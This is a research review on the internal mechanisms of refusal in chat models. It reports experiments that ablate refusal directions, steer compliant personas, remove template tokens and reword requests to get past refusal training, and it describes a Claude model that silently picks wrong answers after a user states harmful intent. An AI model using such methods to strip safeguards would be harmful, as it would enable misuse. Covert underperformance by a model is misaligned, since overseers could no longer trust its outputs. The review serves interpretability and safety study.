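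The moral questions are a better test because the model has to use what it represents to answer them. OLMo's and Qwen's scores changed by two or three questions out of 48, which is within the range that random ablations produced. Both models stopped refusing but could still judge right from wrong about as well as before.

Refusal and moral judgement were less separable in Llama. Removing the refusal direction lowered its score by seven questions, whereas removing random directions of the same size left its accuracy at about 0.747. When Reblitz-Richardson applied the ablation at half strength, the moral judgement score had already fallen by 0.083, while the refusal rate was still 0.90. The refusal direction in Llama seems to overlap with something the model uses for moral judgement.

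Even the OLMo result depends on how the direction is removed. Reblitz-Richardson's main experiment stopped one layer's components from writing along it. Another experiment subtracted it from the whole state after layer 16, and OLMo's refusal rate rose from 62% to 78%. Of the 100 requests, the model newly refused 33 and newly answered 17, while removing any of five random directions changed none of its decisions. Removing a direction for moral judgement in the same way made OLMo refuse 12 more requests and answer none that it had refused before. Judgement and refusal may therefore affect each other in OLMo too, although Reblitz-Richardson notes that those 12 requests may already have been close to the boundary between refusing and answering.

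### How much moral information refusal uses

Reblitz-Richardson argues that OLMo represents a good deal about morality but bases its refusals on very little of it, mainly a narrow harm signal. The evidence comes from activation patching between matched harmful and harmless requests. Each patch changed what reached one of the template tokens after the request, and Reblitz-Richardson measured how far it moved the state along the refusal direction and along a direction for moral judgement.

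To find out which information mattered, Reblitz-Richardson then restricted the patch to a few directions that capture how morally loaded texts differ from neutral ones. If k is the number of directions, the transfer is:

R(k) = (effect of patching only k moral directions) / (effect of the full patch)

In the first set of 23 pairs, the full patch changed the refusal reading by 0.0833. Patching only a single harm direction changed it by 0.0261, a transfer of 0.31 of the full effect. Over all 42 pairs, the transfer was 0.33. The table shows the results of adding more moral directions to the patch.

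| Moral directions patched | Transfer to moral judgement | Transfer to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The effect on moral judgement keeps growing as the patch includes more moral directions, but the effect on refusal levels off after three, near the effect of patching the harm direction alone. Reblitz-Richardson therefore concludes that refusal depends on harm but not on most other moral information.

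The results support a weaker conclusion. The difference between the two kinds of transfer has a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that it would take about 140 pairs to tell whether the difference is real. The harm direction also accounts for only a third of the full effect on refusal. About three quarters of that effect comes from outside the 16 moral directions, and the experiment does not identify the source, which could include the request's specific topic or wording. The experiment also measured changes in internal readings, not in replies. OLMo is not well suited to studying replies because it refused only about 17% of the most serious requests in a separate test that graded requests by the user's intent.

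Other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1, patching moral directions at layer 12 transferred 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, whereas the harm direction alone transferred 0.59. Refusal in Llama therefore seems to draw on a broad range of moral information, which may explain why removing its refusal direction also impaired its moral judgement. In Qwen2.5, the moral directions transferred 0.54 of the effect on refusal, compared with 0.38 for the harm direction alone, but 19 pairs were too few for Reblitz-Richardson to tell whether the transfer to refusal matched the transfer to judgement. GPT-OSS-20B had no patching test, so the only evidence is a correlation between its refusal and harm directions.

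OLMo and Llama may well differ, but the contrast between them and the apparent narrowness of OLMo's refusals also depend on the layer measured. At layer 12, where Reblitz-Richardson compared the two models directly, OLMo's transfer was 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement, a much smaller gap than at layer 16.

### When recognising risk should not lead to refusal

When someone tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, the model should recognise the danger, but refusing to talk can also cause harm. The person is usually expressing distress, not asking for help with a harmful act. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar et al., 2026) studied how models respond to such disclosures, using posts from three social media datasets.

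The researchers computed refusal directions for Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any that mentioned suicide or self-harm. Projecting a model's activations onto its direction still helped predict which disclosures it would refuse, with scores of 0.73 to 0.90 for Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 for Llama, where 0.5 is chance. They also compared removing this direction at every layer with removing a random one. The table gives results for a sample of Reddit posts that deliberately included many the models had refused. "Flagged" means that a language model judge found at least one problem on a 29-item list, such as overlooking signs of danger or giving wrong information about sources of help.

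| Model | Direction removed | Refused | Named the risk | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | None | 35.3% | 49.8% | 44.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | Refusal | 18.6% | 38.4% | 71.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | Random | 31.4% | 51.9% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 34.0% | 73.7% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal | 0.3% | 52.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 30.9% | 74.5% | 46.4% |

Suppressing the direction that leads models to refuse to give instructions for harmful acts also made them refuse people in distress less often, but they named the risk of suicide or self-harm less often too. This happened in all six combinations of model and collection, and the share of flagged replies rose in five of the six. The direction therefore seems to contribute to refusing people in distress, but suppressing it does not produce a good reply.

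The models named the risk less often after the refusal direction was removed, which could mean that the direction carries some recognition of danger as well as the decision to decline. But Goel and colleagues measured recognition from the text of the reply, and a model can represent a risk without mentioning it. Some refusals may also name the risk as the reason for declining, in which case fewer refusals would mean fewer mentions. The random control makes general disruption a less likely explanation, although removing a random direction usually changes a model's internal state very little. The researchers acknowledge that their interventions do not isolate recognition from refusal. Measuring a risk signal inside the model before and after the ablation would be a more direct test.

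Another of their experiments separates harm recognition from refusal more clearly. When the researchers gave Phi-4-mini labels describing the Reddit posts and a response protocol developed with clinicians, it named the risk in every reply and refused only 1.7% of the posts. These instructions also lowered its activation along the refusal direction. Adding the lost amount back raised refusals to 10.5%, but the model still named the risk in 99.8% of its replies. A random change of the same size did not increase refusals. Phi-4-mini could therefore refuse more often while still recognising the risk, at least when its instructions told it to address the danger. Adding the lost amount back did not restore refusals in Llama.

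Giving the models the labels without the protocol did not have the effect we would expect if recognising danger simply led to refusal. On the full set of Reddit posts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 12.9% to 1.2% when the prompt described the signs of suicide risk in the post. Its share of flagged replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%, mostly because more replies failed to respond to the person's distress.

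## What the dialogue format contributes

A chat model can summarise a news article about someone who produced a toxic gas by mixing cleaning products, but it should decline if a user asks how to produce the same gas. The dangerous content is almost the same in both cases, so the difference has to come from how the text is presented.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a sentence on a web page can activate features for particular harms without activating the refusal features. This is because the refusal features are driven by harmful-request features, which respond mostly to requests made to the Assistant. In the proposed pathway, dialogue-role features supply the missing input. They respond to the format of the conversation, for example when a human wrote the turn, when it contains a request, or when the Assistant is about to reply.

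A role is who is speaking, the user or the Assistant. A persona is the character the Assistant takes on, which could be cautious, hostile or eager to please. Instructions can change the persona without changing the role, and the two may affect refusal differently.

### Why information gathers after the request

Attention only carries information forwards, so the template tokens before a request cannot contain anything about it. The tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn come after the whole request and can draw on all of it. They are the same in every conversation, so training can make them a standard place to store the information that the first word of the reply depends on. Yeo and colleagues found that refusal features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B are most active on these tokens, and suggest that fine-tuning with the chat template may be the reason.

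Newlines can have a similar function outside refusal. When Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline before the second line. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the final word only if the researchers intervened on that newline. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. The harmful-request features on the newlines before "Assistant" may similarly help prepare the model's response.

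Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, tested how much refusal depends on the assistant-start tokens. They studied six chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families, and paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens. For every attention head, they measured how much attention the last template token paid to the request and how much to the template tokens after it:

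shift = (attention to a region on harmful requests) − (attention to it on harmless requests)

If an attention head gives the template 0.2 of its attention on harmless requests and 0.4 on harmful ones, its shift towards the template is 0.2. Across the six models, the largest shifts were towards the template and away from the request. One head at layer 17 of Llama-3-8B attended to "tea" in a harmless request, but to "assistant" in the template when the request was harmful.

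This shift could result from a decision to refuse that the model has already made, so it does not show that the model bases its decision on the template. A model needs to look up the word "tea" to begin a helpful answer about tea, but it can begin a refusal with "I" whatever the topic.

Leong and colleagues tested causation with activation patching. They ran a model on a harmful request and replaced what either the template or the request contributed to its attention heads with the corresponding contribution from a harmless run. They then measured how far the last token's final state moved along the direction that separates harmless from harmful requests. Replacing the template's contribution in a few heads moved the state a long way towards the harmless value. Replacing the request's contribution moved it much less, and in most models a large gap remained no matter how many heads they patched.

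The request still matters. When the researchers patched it, they left the template states unchanged, and those states had already collected information from the original harmful request. The comparison therefore concerns only how information reaches the last token before the reply. Most of the information that separates harmful from harmless requests gets there through the other template tokens, and little comes directly from the user's words.

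The researchers also tracked a harm signal at the template tokens of Llama-3-8B, using requests reworded or extended to get past the model's refusal training. When the model refused anyway, few of its early-layer states at the last template tokens registered as harmful, but the share rose sharply in the middle layers, to about the level for plain harmful requests. When the model complied, the share rose only a little. But the researchers found this signal by comparing harmful and harmless requests at the template tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found that states mainly reflect refusal. The signal may therefore reflect a decision to refuse as much as a recognition of harm.

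The harm signal also appears outside the template. Probes from the template's last token at layer 14 could distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones over the first 50 tokens. Leong and colleagues used such probes to monitor replies as the models wrote them, and strengthened the harm signal whenever a probe detected it. On one collection of disguised requests, this reduced Gemma-2-9B's compliance rate from 94.3% to 11.9%. A model can therefore still refuse after it has begun to answer, although it seems to do so too rarely without this intervention.

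### Removing the assistant-start tokens

In a more direct test, Zhao and colleagues gave three models harmful requests from AdvBench, with and without the template tokens that normally follow the request, to see whether the models would still refuse without them.

| Model | Refused with the tokens | Refused without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
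| Qwen2-7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

All three models refused less often, with the largest drop in Llama-3. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models may not form a refusal signal until they have processed the removed tokens, and see their result as support for the work of Leong and colleagues. But most refusals remained in every model, so these tokens cannot be the only place where a refusal forms. The prompts also kept the opening marker of the user's turn, so only part of the dialogue format was missing.

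Yeo and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and refusals fell in both. They explain the result differently, arguing that the drop does not necessarily mean that refusal features are absent. Chat models almost never see a request without these tokens in training, so they may behave abnormally on such a prompt for reasons unrelated to refusal.

Without a marker that ends the user's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Zhao and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they would have counted such a continuation as a failure to refuse, even if it was harmless.

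Yeo and colleagues' own measurements complicate their objection, because the refusal features became much less active without the tokens. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since deleting the tokens where a signal peaks also deletes the peak. The rest could mean that the model needs the tokens to turn harmful content into a refusal signal, which is how Zhao and colleagues interpret their result. It could also mean that an unnatural prompt disturbs many features, including the refusal features.

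Deleting the dialogue-format tokens removes the information that the Assistant speaks next, but it also removes a few positions in which the model can collect information, as well as the familiar form of the prompt. A better test would replace the tokens with the same number of neutral ones, which removes the role but keeps the positions, and separately put the request into another valid format that keeps the role, such as a written interview. If refusals fell with the neutral tokens but not with the interview, that would be much better evidence that the role matters.

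### Declining for lack of knowledge

The clearest account of what dialogue-role features do comes from a different kind of refusal. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, with no dialogue format. It answered "Pickleball", which was a guess, because the model has no information about anyone of that name. When a user asked the Assistant the question, the model apologised and said it could not find a record of him. The two prompts differ in wording as well as format, but in the attribution graph for the apology, the format plays a specific part.

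In the graph, features that are active on almost any conversation between a human and the Assistant directly activate a group of "can't answer" features. The "can't answer" features respond when the Assistant questions a premise or lacks information it needs. Features for unfamiliar names also activate them. Features for sports push the model towards naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them. In a conversation, the model therefore declines by default, and something has to switch this default off before it can answer.

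That something appears to be a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features. On the same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features related to Jordan activate them, and they suppress the "can't answer" features. The researchers tested the circuit on several prompts, all of them in the dialogue format:

| Question | Intervention | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | None | Apologises |
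| Batkin's sport | Activate known-answer features | Names an apparently random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | None | "Basketball" |
| Jordan's sport | Suppress known-answer features | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Activate unfamiliar-name features | Does not decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | None | Apologises |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Activate known-answer features | Invents an answer |
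| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | None | Names a paper he did not write |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Suppress known-answer features | Eventually declines |

The Karpathy case shows how the circuit can fail. The name of Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, weakly activates some of the known-answer features even though the model cannot name one of his papers. This seems to be enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model invents an answer. Familiarity with a name is usually a good proxy for knowing the fact, but not in this case.

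Most of the interventions worked as the graph predicted, but activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, perhaps because the known-answer features were still suppressing the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues also had to use strengths well above the features' normal activity, and they conclude that the circuit is only part of the mechanism. They did not report the most direct test of the circuit's first step, which would have been to suppress the general dialogue features and see whether the model went back to guessing.

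The dialogue format alone activates the "can't answer" features, so the model declines a question by default unless there is evidence that it knows the answer. Refusal over harm works in almost the reverse way, since the format alone doesn't cause it and evidence of harm does. A model that overlooks a fact it knows will therefore decline a question it could have answered, whereas one that overlooks a danger will help with something it should have refused.

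A model can begin with "I apologize" both when it refuses a harmful request and when it declines because of missing information or its own limits, so a researcher who measures only the first word cannot tell the two apart. Joad and colleagues' results suggest that the mechanisms are at least partly separate, because after they removed a safety direction from Gemma, it still declined many requests for the second kind of reason. It is less clear whether the two kinds of refusal share a stage just before the reply, because Lindsey and colleagues drew separate graphs for them and did not test whether suppressing one group of refusal features affects the other kind of reply.

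### Persona and refusal

Zhong and Li (June 2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, kept the chat template fixed and changed the Assistant's character in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They derived a compliant-persona direction by comparing internal states under instructions to be compliant with states under instructions to be the opposite. They then added this direction at layer 20 while each model processed 313 harmful requests. Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%.

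Only some of the lost refusals became harmful answers. Zhong and Li classified replies as refusals, bypasses of refusal, or degenerate, meaning incoherent or giving only fragments. With the persona added, 42.2% of Llama's replies were bypasses and 56.2% were degenerate, so the steering damaged the model as well as changing its character. But 25.9% of Qwen's replies were degenerate before any intervention, so the "degenerate" label may also apply to replies from a model that works normally.

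The researchers then tried to bring refusal back, either by adding the refusal direction or by projecting out the persona direction at a chosen layer:

| Added to the compliant persona | Llama refused | Llama degenerate | Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.6% | 56.2% | 31.9% |
| Refusal direction, early (layer 14) | 2.6% | 1.6% | 23.0% |
| Refusal direction, layer 22 | 42.8% | 26.5% | 69.6% |
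| Refusal direction, layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 9.9% | 70.0% |
| Persona removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 52.1% | 28.1% |
| Persona removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 67.1% |
| Persona removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 3.8% | 75.7% |
| Persona removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 31.3% | 38.3% |
| Random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 54.0% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li argue that the model still forms a refusal signal under the persona, and that the persona controls whether later layers express it. If the persona prevented the model from forming the signal, supplying the refusal direction early should restore refusals, but this had almost no effect in Llama and lowered refusals further in Qwen. Supplying it late restored many refusals.

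Several of these results follow partly from the experiment's design. Steering at layer 20 cannot change earlier layers, so any refusal signal the model had already formed there had to remain intact. The researchers also add the persona at layer 20, so removing it at layer 18 is too early to undo the addition, while removing it at layer 20 cancels the addition immediately. We would therefore expect the near-complete recovery at layer 20 no matter where the persona has its effect.

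In Llama, most refusals returned when the researchers removed the persona at layer 22, two layers after adding it, but only about half returned when they removed it at layer 24. Later layers seem to use the persona signal gradually, and much of its effect on refusal comes after layer 22. The random control is again weak.

The effect of adding the refusal direction early is also hard to interpret. In Llama, 95.8% of the replies became bypasses under the three-way labels, and Llama Guard classified 98.1% as unsafe. But the classifier from StrongREJECT, the collection that supplied the requests, counted only 0.8% as successful harmful answers. Such replies contain no recognisable refusal, but they don't seem to help the user either. Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding the direction early may cause a separate kind of failure, and they base their main claim on removing the persona instead.

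They also compared the persona direction with the refusal direction. The cosine between the two is −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, far from the −1 of an exact reversal but still several times larger in magnitude than the cosines with a random direction, which stay below 0.045. Each unit of persona steering in Llama therefore also subtracts 0.18 units along the refusal direction. This could account for some of the lost refusals, especially when the steering is strong, but probably not all of them.

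The study shows that a strong persona signal in late layers can override a refusal, but not that a model's ordinary persona helps it refuse, because none of the 11 conditions removed the persona direction from an unsteered model. The researchers also measured an "assistant axis", which separates the model's default character from the characters it adopts when prompts disrupt that default. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen, so refusing does not look like a stronger form of being the default Assistant. The effect of role was not tested, since every request came from a user and every reply from the Assistant.

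### Testing role alone

None of these studies removed role features alone across many prompts and models. The closest experiment, on the bleach and ammonia request, used a single prompt, and the researchers reversed the features' activity instead of setting it to zero.

A broader test would keep every template token and set only the role features to zero, or to their average on text outside conversations. The test would have to let the attention patterns change. If role helps the model recognise a harmful request, the harmful-request features should weaken. The harmful-request features should stay active while the refusal features weaken if role matters only for turning that recognition into a refusal. Removing equally active features that respond to the template tokens for other reasons, such as line-break features, would show how much of the effect is specific to role.

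The same dangerous sentence could appear in a user's turn, in the Assistant's own turn or in an article that a user asks the model to summarise. The article is the hardest case because it is part of a user's request, but the request is not for help with the harm. A model that refused whenever it detected both harmful content and a user would refuse to summarise the article.

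## How harm signals reach the refusal signal

In the proposed pathway, harm features strengthen the refusal signal. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku contain this connection, but only for a few prompts, and outsiders cannot inspect the model. Researchers working with open models work backwards from the refusal direction, looking for the earlier features and components that determine how strongly a request activates it.

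### Early features that raise the refusal signal

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, did this with gradients, which measure how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. They measured refusal in Gemma-2-2B as the reading along the refusal direction at layer 15, at the last template token. They then calculated how sensitive this reading was to small changes in the residual stream at layer 5. The result, for each token of the prompt, is a list of numbers g. A sparse-autoencoder feature writes a fixed pattern d into the residual stream, so its effect on refusal is roughly:

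effect of one extra unit of the feature ≈ g · d

Suppose the residual stream has two numbers and g = (0.5, −0.2). A feature for sexual content that writes (0.8, 0.6) has an effect of 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, so strengthening it raises the refusal reading. A feature for greetings that writes (−0.6, 0.8) has an effect of −0.30 − 0.16 = −0.46, so strengthening it lowers the reading. One calculation scores every feature at once, which is much faster than ablating them one by one.

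One test prompt asked for a strategy for hugging a person, which Gemma normally provides. The feature with the largest positive effect responds to sexual content, and others in the top five respond to sexual violence and domination. The features with the most negative effects include ones for social gestures, farewells and greetings. When the researchers added the sexual-content feature at the prompt tokens, Gemma refused and said it could not generate sexually explicit content.

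The other two prompts gave similar results. For a question about a laboratory experiment with bacteria, adding a feature for infectious disease made Gemma refuse to help with a potentially dangerous pathogen. For a question about getting a client to pay, adding a feature for scams made it refuse to explain how to scam people. Adding the refusal direction also caused refusals, but these stayed closer to what the user had asked. The early features therefore seem to affect both whether Gemma refuses and how it interprets the request.

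A commenter on the write-up objected that the reasons models state for refusing are weak evidence, because models seem to decide to refuse first and justify the refusal afterwards. Internal measurements are better evidence. In these measurements, the top features for the hugging prompt raised the refusal signal more than randomly chosen features did.

However, a feature can have a large gradient without being active on the prompt. The method shows what would happen if the feature became stronger. Gemma answered all three questions when nobody intervened, so the features are possible triggers of refusal, not causes of refusals that occurred. Lee and colleagues chose prompts close to the border between answering and refusing. They suspect that on plainly harmful requests the refusal signal is already near its maximum, which would leave little gradient to measure. Their study was a short project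 with three handwritten prompts and one arbitrarily chosen early layer.

Yeo and colleagues tested the connection on requests that models do refuse. Reversing harm features roughly halved the activity of refusal features in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It also reduced the probability that the reply would begin with "I" by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for random features. Since refusal activity fell similarly in both models, the larger drop in Gemma could mean that its harm features also influence the reply by another route. The researchers found separate signs that these features act on the final template tokens, where they may affect refusal directly. Alternatively, the two models may have started from different log-odds, in which case the same internal change would move their probabilities by different amounts.

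The way Yeo and colleagues chose features may exaggerate the connection between harm and refusal. All the features lie close to the refusal direction, so the "harm" features (those not shared by every category of harm) may themselves add some refusal signal. Reversing them would then weaken later refusal features even if the model had no separate step that turns harm into refusal.

### Activity and influence

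Researchers often look for refusal features among those most active on harmful requests, but such a feature may respond to the topic without affecting the reply. Suppose one feature has an activity of 10 and adds 0.01 to the refusal score per unit of activity, while another has an activity of 1 and adds 0.4 per unit. The first ranks much higher by activity, but it adds only 0.1 to the score, while the second adds 0.4.

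Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CRaFT*, compared the two kinds of ranking in Gemma-3-1B. They drew attribution graphs with a cross-layer transcoder and measured each feature's influence by adding up its paths to "I", which usually opens a refusal, and "Okay", which usually opens an answer. They also compared two ways of choosing prompts. One contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones. The other used only harmful prompts for which "I" and "Okay" were about equally likely, much as Lee and colleagues had used borderline prompts.

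For each of the four combinations, they reversed the highest-ranked feature and measured how often a safety classifier judged replies to harmful requests to be unsafe. Without intervention, the rate was 5%.

| Prompts used to rank features | Ranked by activity | Ranked by influence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless | 3% | 34% |
| Borderline | 5% | 62% |

The features ranked highest by influence affected refusal, but those ranked highest by activity had no visible effect. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the 62%, because its scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following changed by at most half a percentage point. The 34% is less convincing, because a language model that judged how specific and convincing the replies were gave them an average of only 0.67 out of 5, compared with 0.42 without an intervention.

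The comparison covers only four features in one small model, so it cannot show how reliable each ranking is in general. It also does not show that features for harmful topics are unimportant, since reversing one may change nothing if enough others still feed the refusal signal. As in the ranking for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the influence score does not distinguish paths that help refusal from paths that hinder it.

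### A circuit for the refusal direction

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by tracing connections between whole components instead of features. Each edge in their graphs carries the output of one attention or feed-forward layer to a later component. They used a gradient method to score the 260,956 possible edges between the start of the model and the refusal direction at layer 15, and kept those that seemed to contribute most.

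To test a circuit, they compared a clean run, in which the model processed a harmful request normally, with a corrupted run on the same request, in which they erased the refusal direction at every layer. They then mixed the two runs. If m is the total refusal reading at layer 15, added up over the prompt tokens, the two scores are:

- F = (m with only the circuit clean − m corrupted) / (m clean − m corrupted)
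- N = (m clean − m with only the circuit corrupted) / (m clean − m corrupted)

F measures how much of the signal the circuit recovers by itself, and N measures how much of the signal the model loses without the circuit. Suppose the signal is 10 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If it is 9 when only the circuit keeps its clean values, F is 90%. If it is 2 when only the circuit has corrupted values, N is 80%.

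Evaluating a circuit requires both scores because either can be high without the other. If two routes can each carry the whole signal, a circuit containing only one of them has an F of 100% but an N of 0%, because the other route can still carry the signal. If the signal requires two inputs together, a circuit containing only one of them has an F of 0% but an N of 100%.

The researchers found a graph of 699 edges, or 0.27% of the candidates, that scored an F of 98.84% and an N of 93.90% on 64 new harmful prompts. Every edge lies on a complete path from the model's first internal state to the refusal direction. By these measures, a small part of the model is enough to rebuild the refusal signal after it has been erased, and the rest can rebuild very little of it.

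The restoration experiment used a different set of edges, the 3,000 with the highest scores, whether or not they formed complete paths. Removing an edge here meant giving it the value from the corrupted run. The table shows the average log-odds that the reply would begin with a refusing word.

| Condition | Refusal log-odds |
|---|---|
| Normal | 4.943 |
| 3,000 edges removed | −9.734 |
| Edges removed, refusal reading restored | 4.099 |
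| Edges removed, whole state at layer 15 restored | 4.943 |

The share recovered by restoring only the refusal reading follows from the first three rows:

- Lost: 4.943 − (−9.734) = 14.677
- Recovered: 4.099 − (−9.734) = 13.833
- Share recovered: 13.833 / 14.677 = 94.2%

The 95% confidence interval is 90.7% to 97.6%, so most of the effect of these edges on the first word passes through one number per token, the reading along the refusal direction. The last row is only a check on the method.

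However, the experiment's design makes a high figure likely. The replacement values came from a run in which the researchers had erased the refusal direction, so they differed from the normal values mainly because that direction was missing. Restoring the reading should remove much of that difference.

For a related reason, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu do not claim to have found how the refusal signal forms naturally from a request. Suppose a layer-8 component detects a dangerous object and writes this information at right angles to the refusal direction. A layer-12 component then reads it and adds to the refusal signal. Erasing the refusal direction doesn't change the information passed from layer 8 to layer 12, so that edge has the same value in both runs and scores zero. Only the later edge, from layer 12 to the refusal direction, scores high. The method can therefore find the components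 that write the refusal signal but miss the ones that detected the harm.

Another way to trace the circuit would be to contrast a harmful request with a harmless one instead of erasing a direction. The researchers did something similar for sycophancy, using opposing instructions, and found a much larger circuit. When they changed only the reading along the direction measured on the prompt, a connected graph of 16,451 edges recovered the full effect. When they changed the instructions, even a graph of 200,000 edges reached an F of only 82.9%. The path from a harmful request to the refusal direction could also involve many more than 699 edges.

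Some evidence suggests that layer 15 is a natural place to divide the process. The researchers joined the 699-edge graph to a 10,000-edge graph that runs from layer 15 to the output. The combined circuit had an F of 85.6% for the first word of the reply, compared with 71.1% for an equally large circuit selected in one step from input to output. The model refused 90.6% of harmful prompts with only the combined circuit intact, and 51.6% with only the one-step circuit. However, the combined circuit passed on the whole internal state at layer 15, not just the refusal reading, so this result does not show that everything relevant to refusal lies along one direction.

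### The components that write the signal

The template tokens after the request are always the same, so any difference in the model's activations at those tokens between harmful and harmless requests must come through attention. Feed-forward layers can only strengthen, weaken or transform the information that attention moves there.

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this division of labour. In Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral Small 3.2, attention layers supplied most of the signal that separates harmful from harmless requests. The contributions of feed-forward layers were more spread out, and some worked against the refusal direction.

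The researchers removed the refusal direction from the outputs of selected attention and feed-forward layers to find which layers mattered, without editing the residual stream directly. Removing it from 28% to 48% of the earlier components produced 88% to 101% of the full effect on refusal. Removing it from only the remaining components produced few harmful replies in Gemma (1.6%) and Phi (3.3%), but more in Mistral (17.8%) and Qwen3 (34.6%). Mistral and Qwen3 therefore seem to write the signal more redundantly.

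These percentages are shares of components, not edges, and are compatible with the 699 edges in Qwen2.5. Because a single component sends its output to many later ones, a circuit can include a large share of the components while using very few of the edges between them.

In OLMo-3-7B, many attention heads contribute to the refusal signal. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much each head contributed specifically to the refusal decision at the template token where that decision forms. The largest contributor accounted for 11.7% of the total, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. Feed-forward layers supplied 38% of the signal written at that token. None of the top ten heads simply copied the harm signal into the refusal signal.

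One attention head might still start the refusal process even if many others carry it out. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) proposes that a "gate" head responds to sensitive content and that later "amplifier" heads strengthen the resulting refusal signal. The study used pairs of sensitive and harmless prompts, covering both political censorship and harmful requests. In Qwen3-8B, the signal for sensitive content forms at layers 15 and 16, and the proposed gate is at layer 17. On politically sensitive prompts, the gate attends to the sensitive word, while the amplifiers attend mostly to formatting tokens.

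This gate ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads by direct contribution to the output on 120 pairs of prompts, so a search for the largest direct contributors would miss it. But when Frank removed it, five of the six later heads tested contributed less to refusal. Removing candidate gates had the same effect on three of five later heads in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma-2-2B.

The candidate gate heads have small effects. In Qwen3, sensitive and harmless prompts differ in how likely the model is to give the harmless prompt's answer. Frank swapped the head's activity between the two kinds of prompt and measured how much of this gap closed. Removing the sensitive activity closed 1.13% of the gap, and adding it to a harmless prompt caused a shift equal to 0.34% of the gap. None of 10,000 random relabellings produced a combined effect as large, so the effect is probably real, but most of the gap must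 depend on something else. In Phi, removing the candidate gate left all 30 refusals in place, and intervening on 26 heads still left 18. The evidence supports the claim that an early head contributes to later refusal signals, but not that it decides the reply.

The layer at which harm information affects refusal also differs between models. When Reblitz-Richardson patched between matched requests at layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B, adding harmful information raised the refusal reading by 0.142, but removing it changed the reading by only −0.014, indistinguishable from zero. Below layer 15, removing it consistently lowered the reading. By layer 16, Llama seems to have turned the harm signal into a refusal signal that no longer depends on the harm signal. In OLMo, removing harmful information still lowered the reading at the layer where the refusal signal is usually measured.

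The connection can also weaken between the request and the reply. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) found in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* that when models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse, the internal contrast between harmful and harmless requests can stay strong at the request but shrink at the assistant-start tokens.

### How refusal features can block an answer

A preliminary study that Anthropic published in November 2025 shows how a particular harm feature and a particular refusal feature interact inside an attention head, which none of the studies above does. It examines a form of refusal in which the model never says that it is refusing. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 multiple-choice questions in the study, each of which had two possible answers. When the prompt began with a statement that the user intended to do something harmful with the answer,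 accuracy fell to 48.1%.

With two choices, guessing would score about 50%, while deliberately choosing the wrong answer every time would score 0%. The result therefore looks more like a disrupted choice than a consistent strategy of giving wrong answers.

The researchers first checked whether the model still represented the right answer. Claude's features for correct answers remained more active on the right answer than on the wrong one in 93% of cases. However, the attention heads that normally select the answer often attended to the wrong one. The error therefore arises while the model is selecting an answer, not in a later layer that reverses a correct selection.

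An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query from the token it is processing with a key from each earlier token. A higher score means that the head copies more information from that token. Because features contribute to both queries and keys, the score is approximately a sum over pairs of features:

score = sum of (query feature × key feature × weight of the pair)

On an ordinary question, the process works as follows:

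1. Features for correct answers contribute to the key at the right answer.
2. At the end of the prompt, a feature for needing a multiple-choice answer contributes to the query.
3. This pair has a positive weight, so the head attends to the right answer and copies its letter forward.

A harmful intent adds a competing interaction:

1. Harm-detection features contribute to the keys at the answers.
2. A "refuse-and-redirect" feature, which usually responds when the Assistant declines a harmful request and offers an alternative, contributes to the query.
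3. This pair has a negative weight, so it lowers the attention score. If it lowers the right answer's score enough, the head attends to the wrong answer instead.

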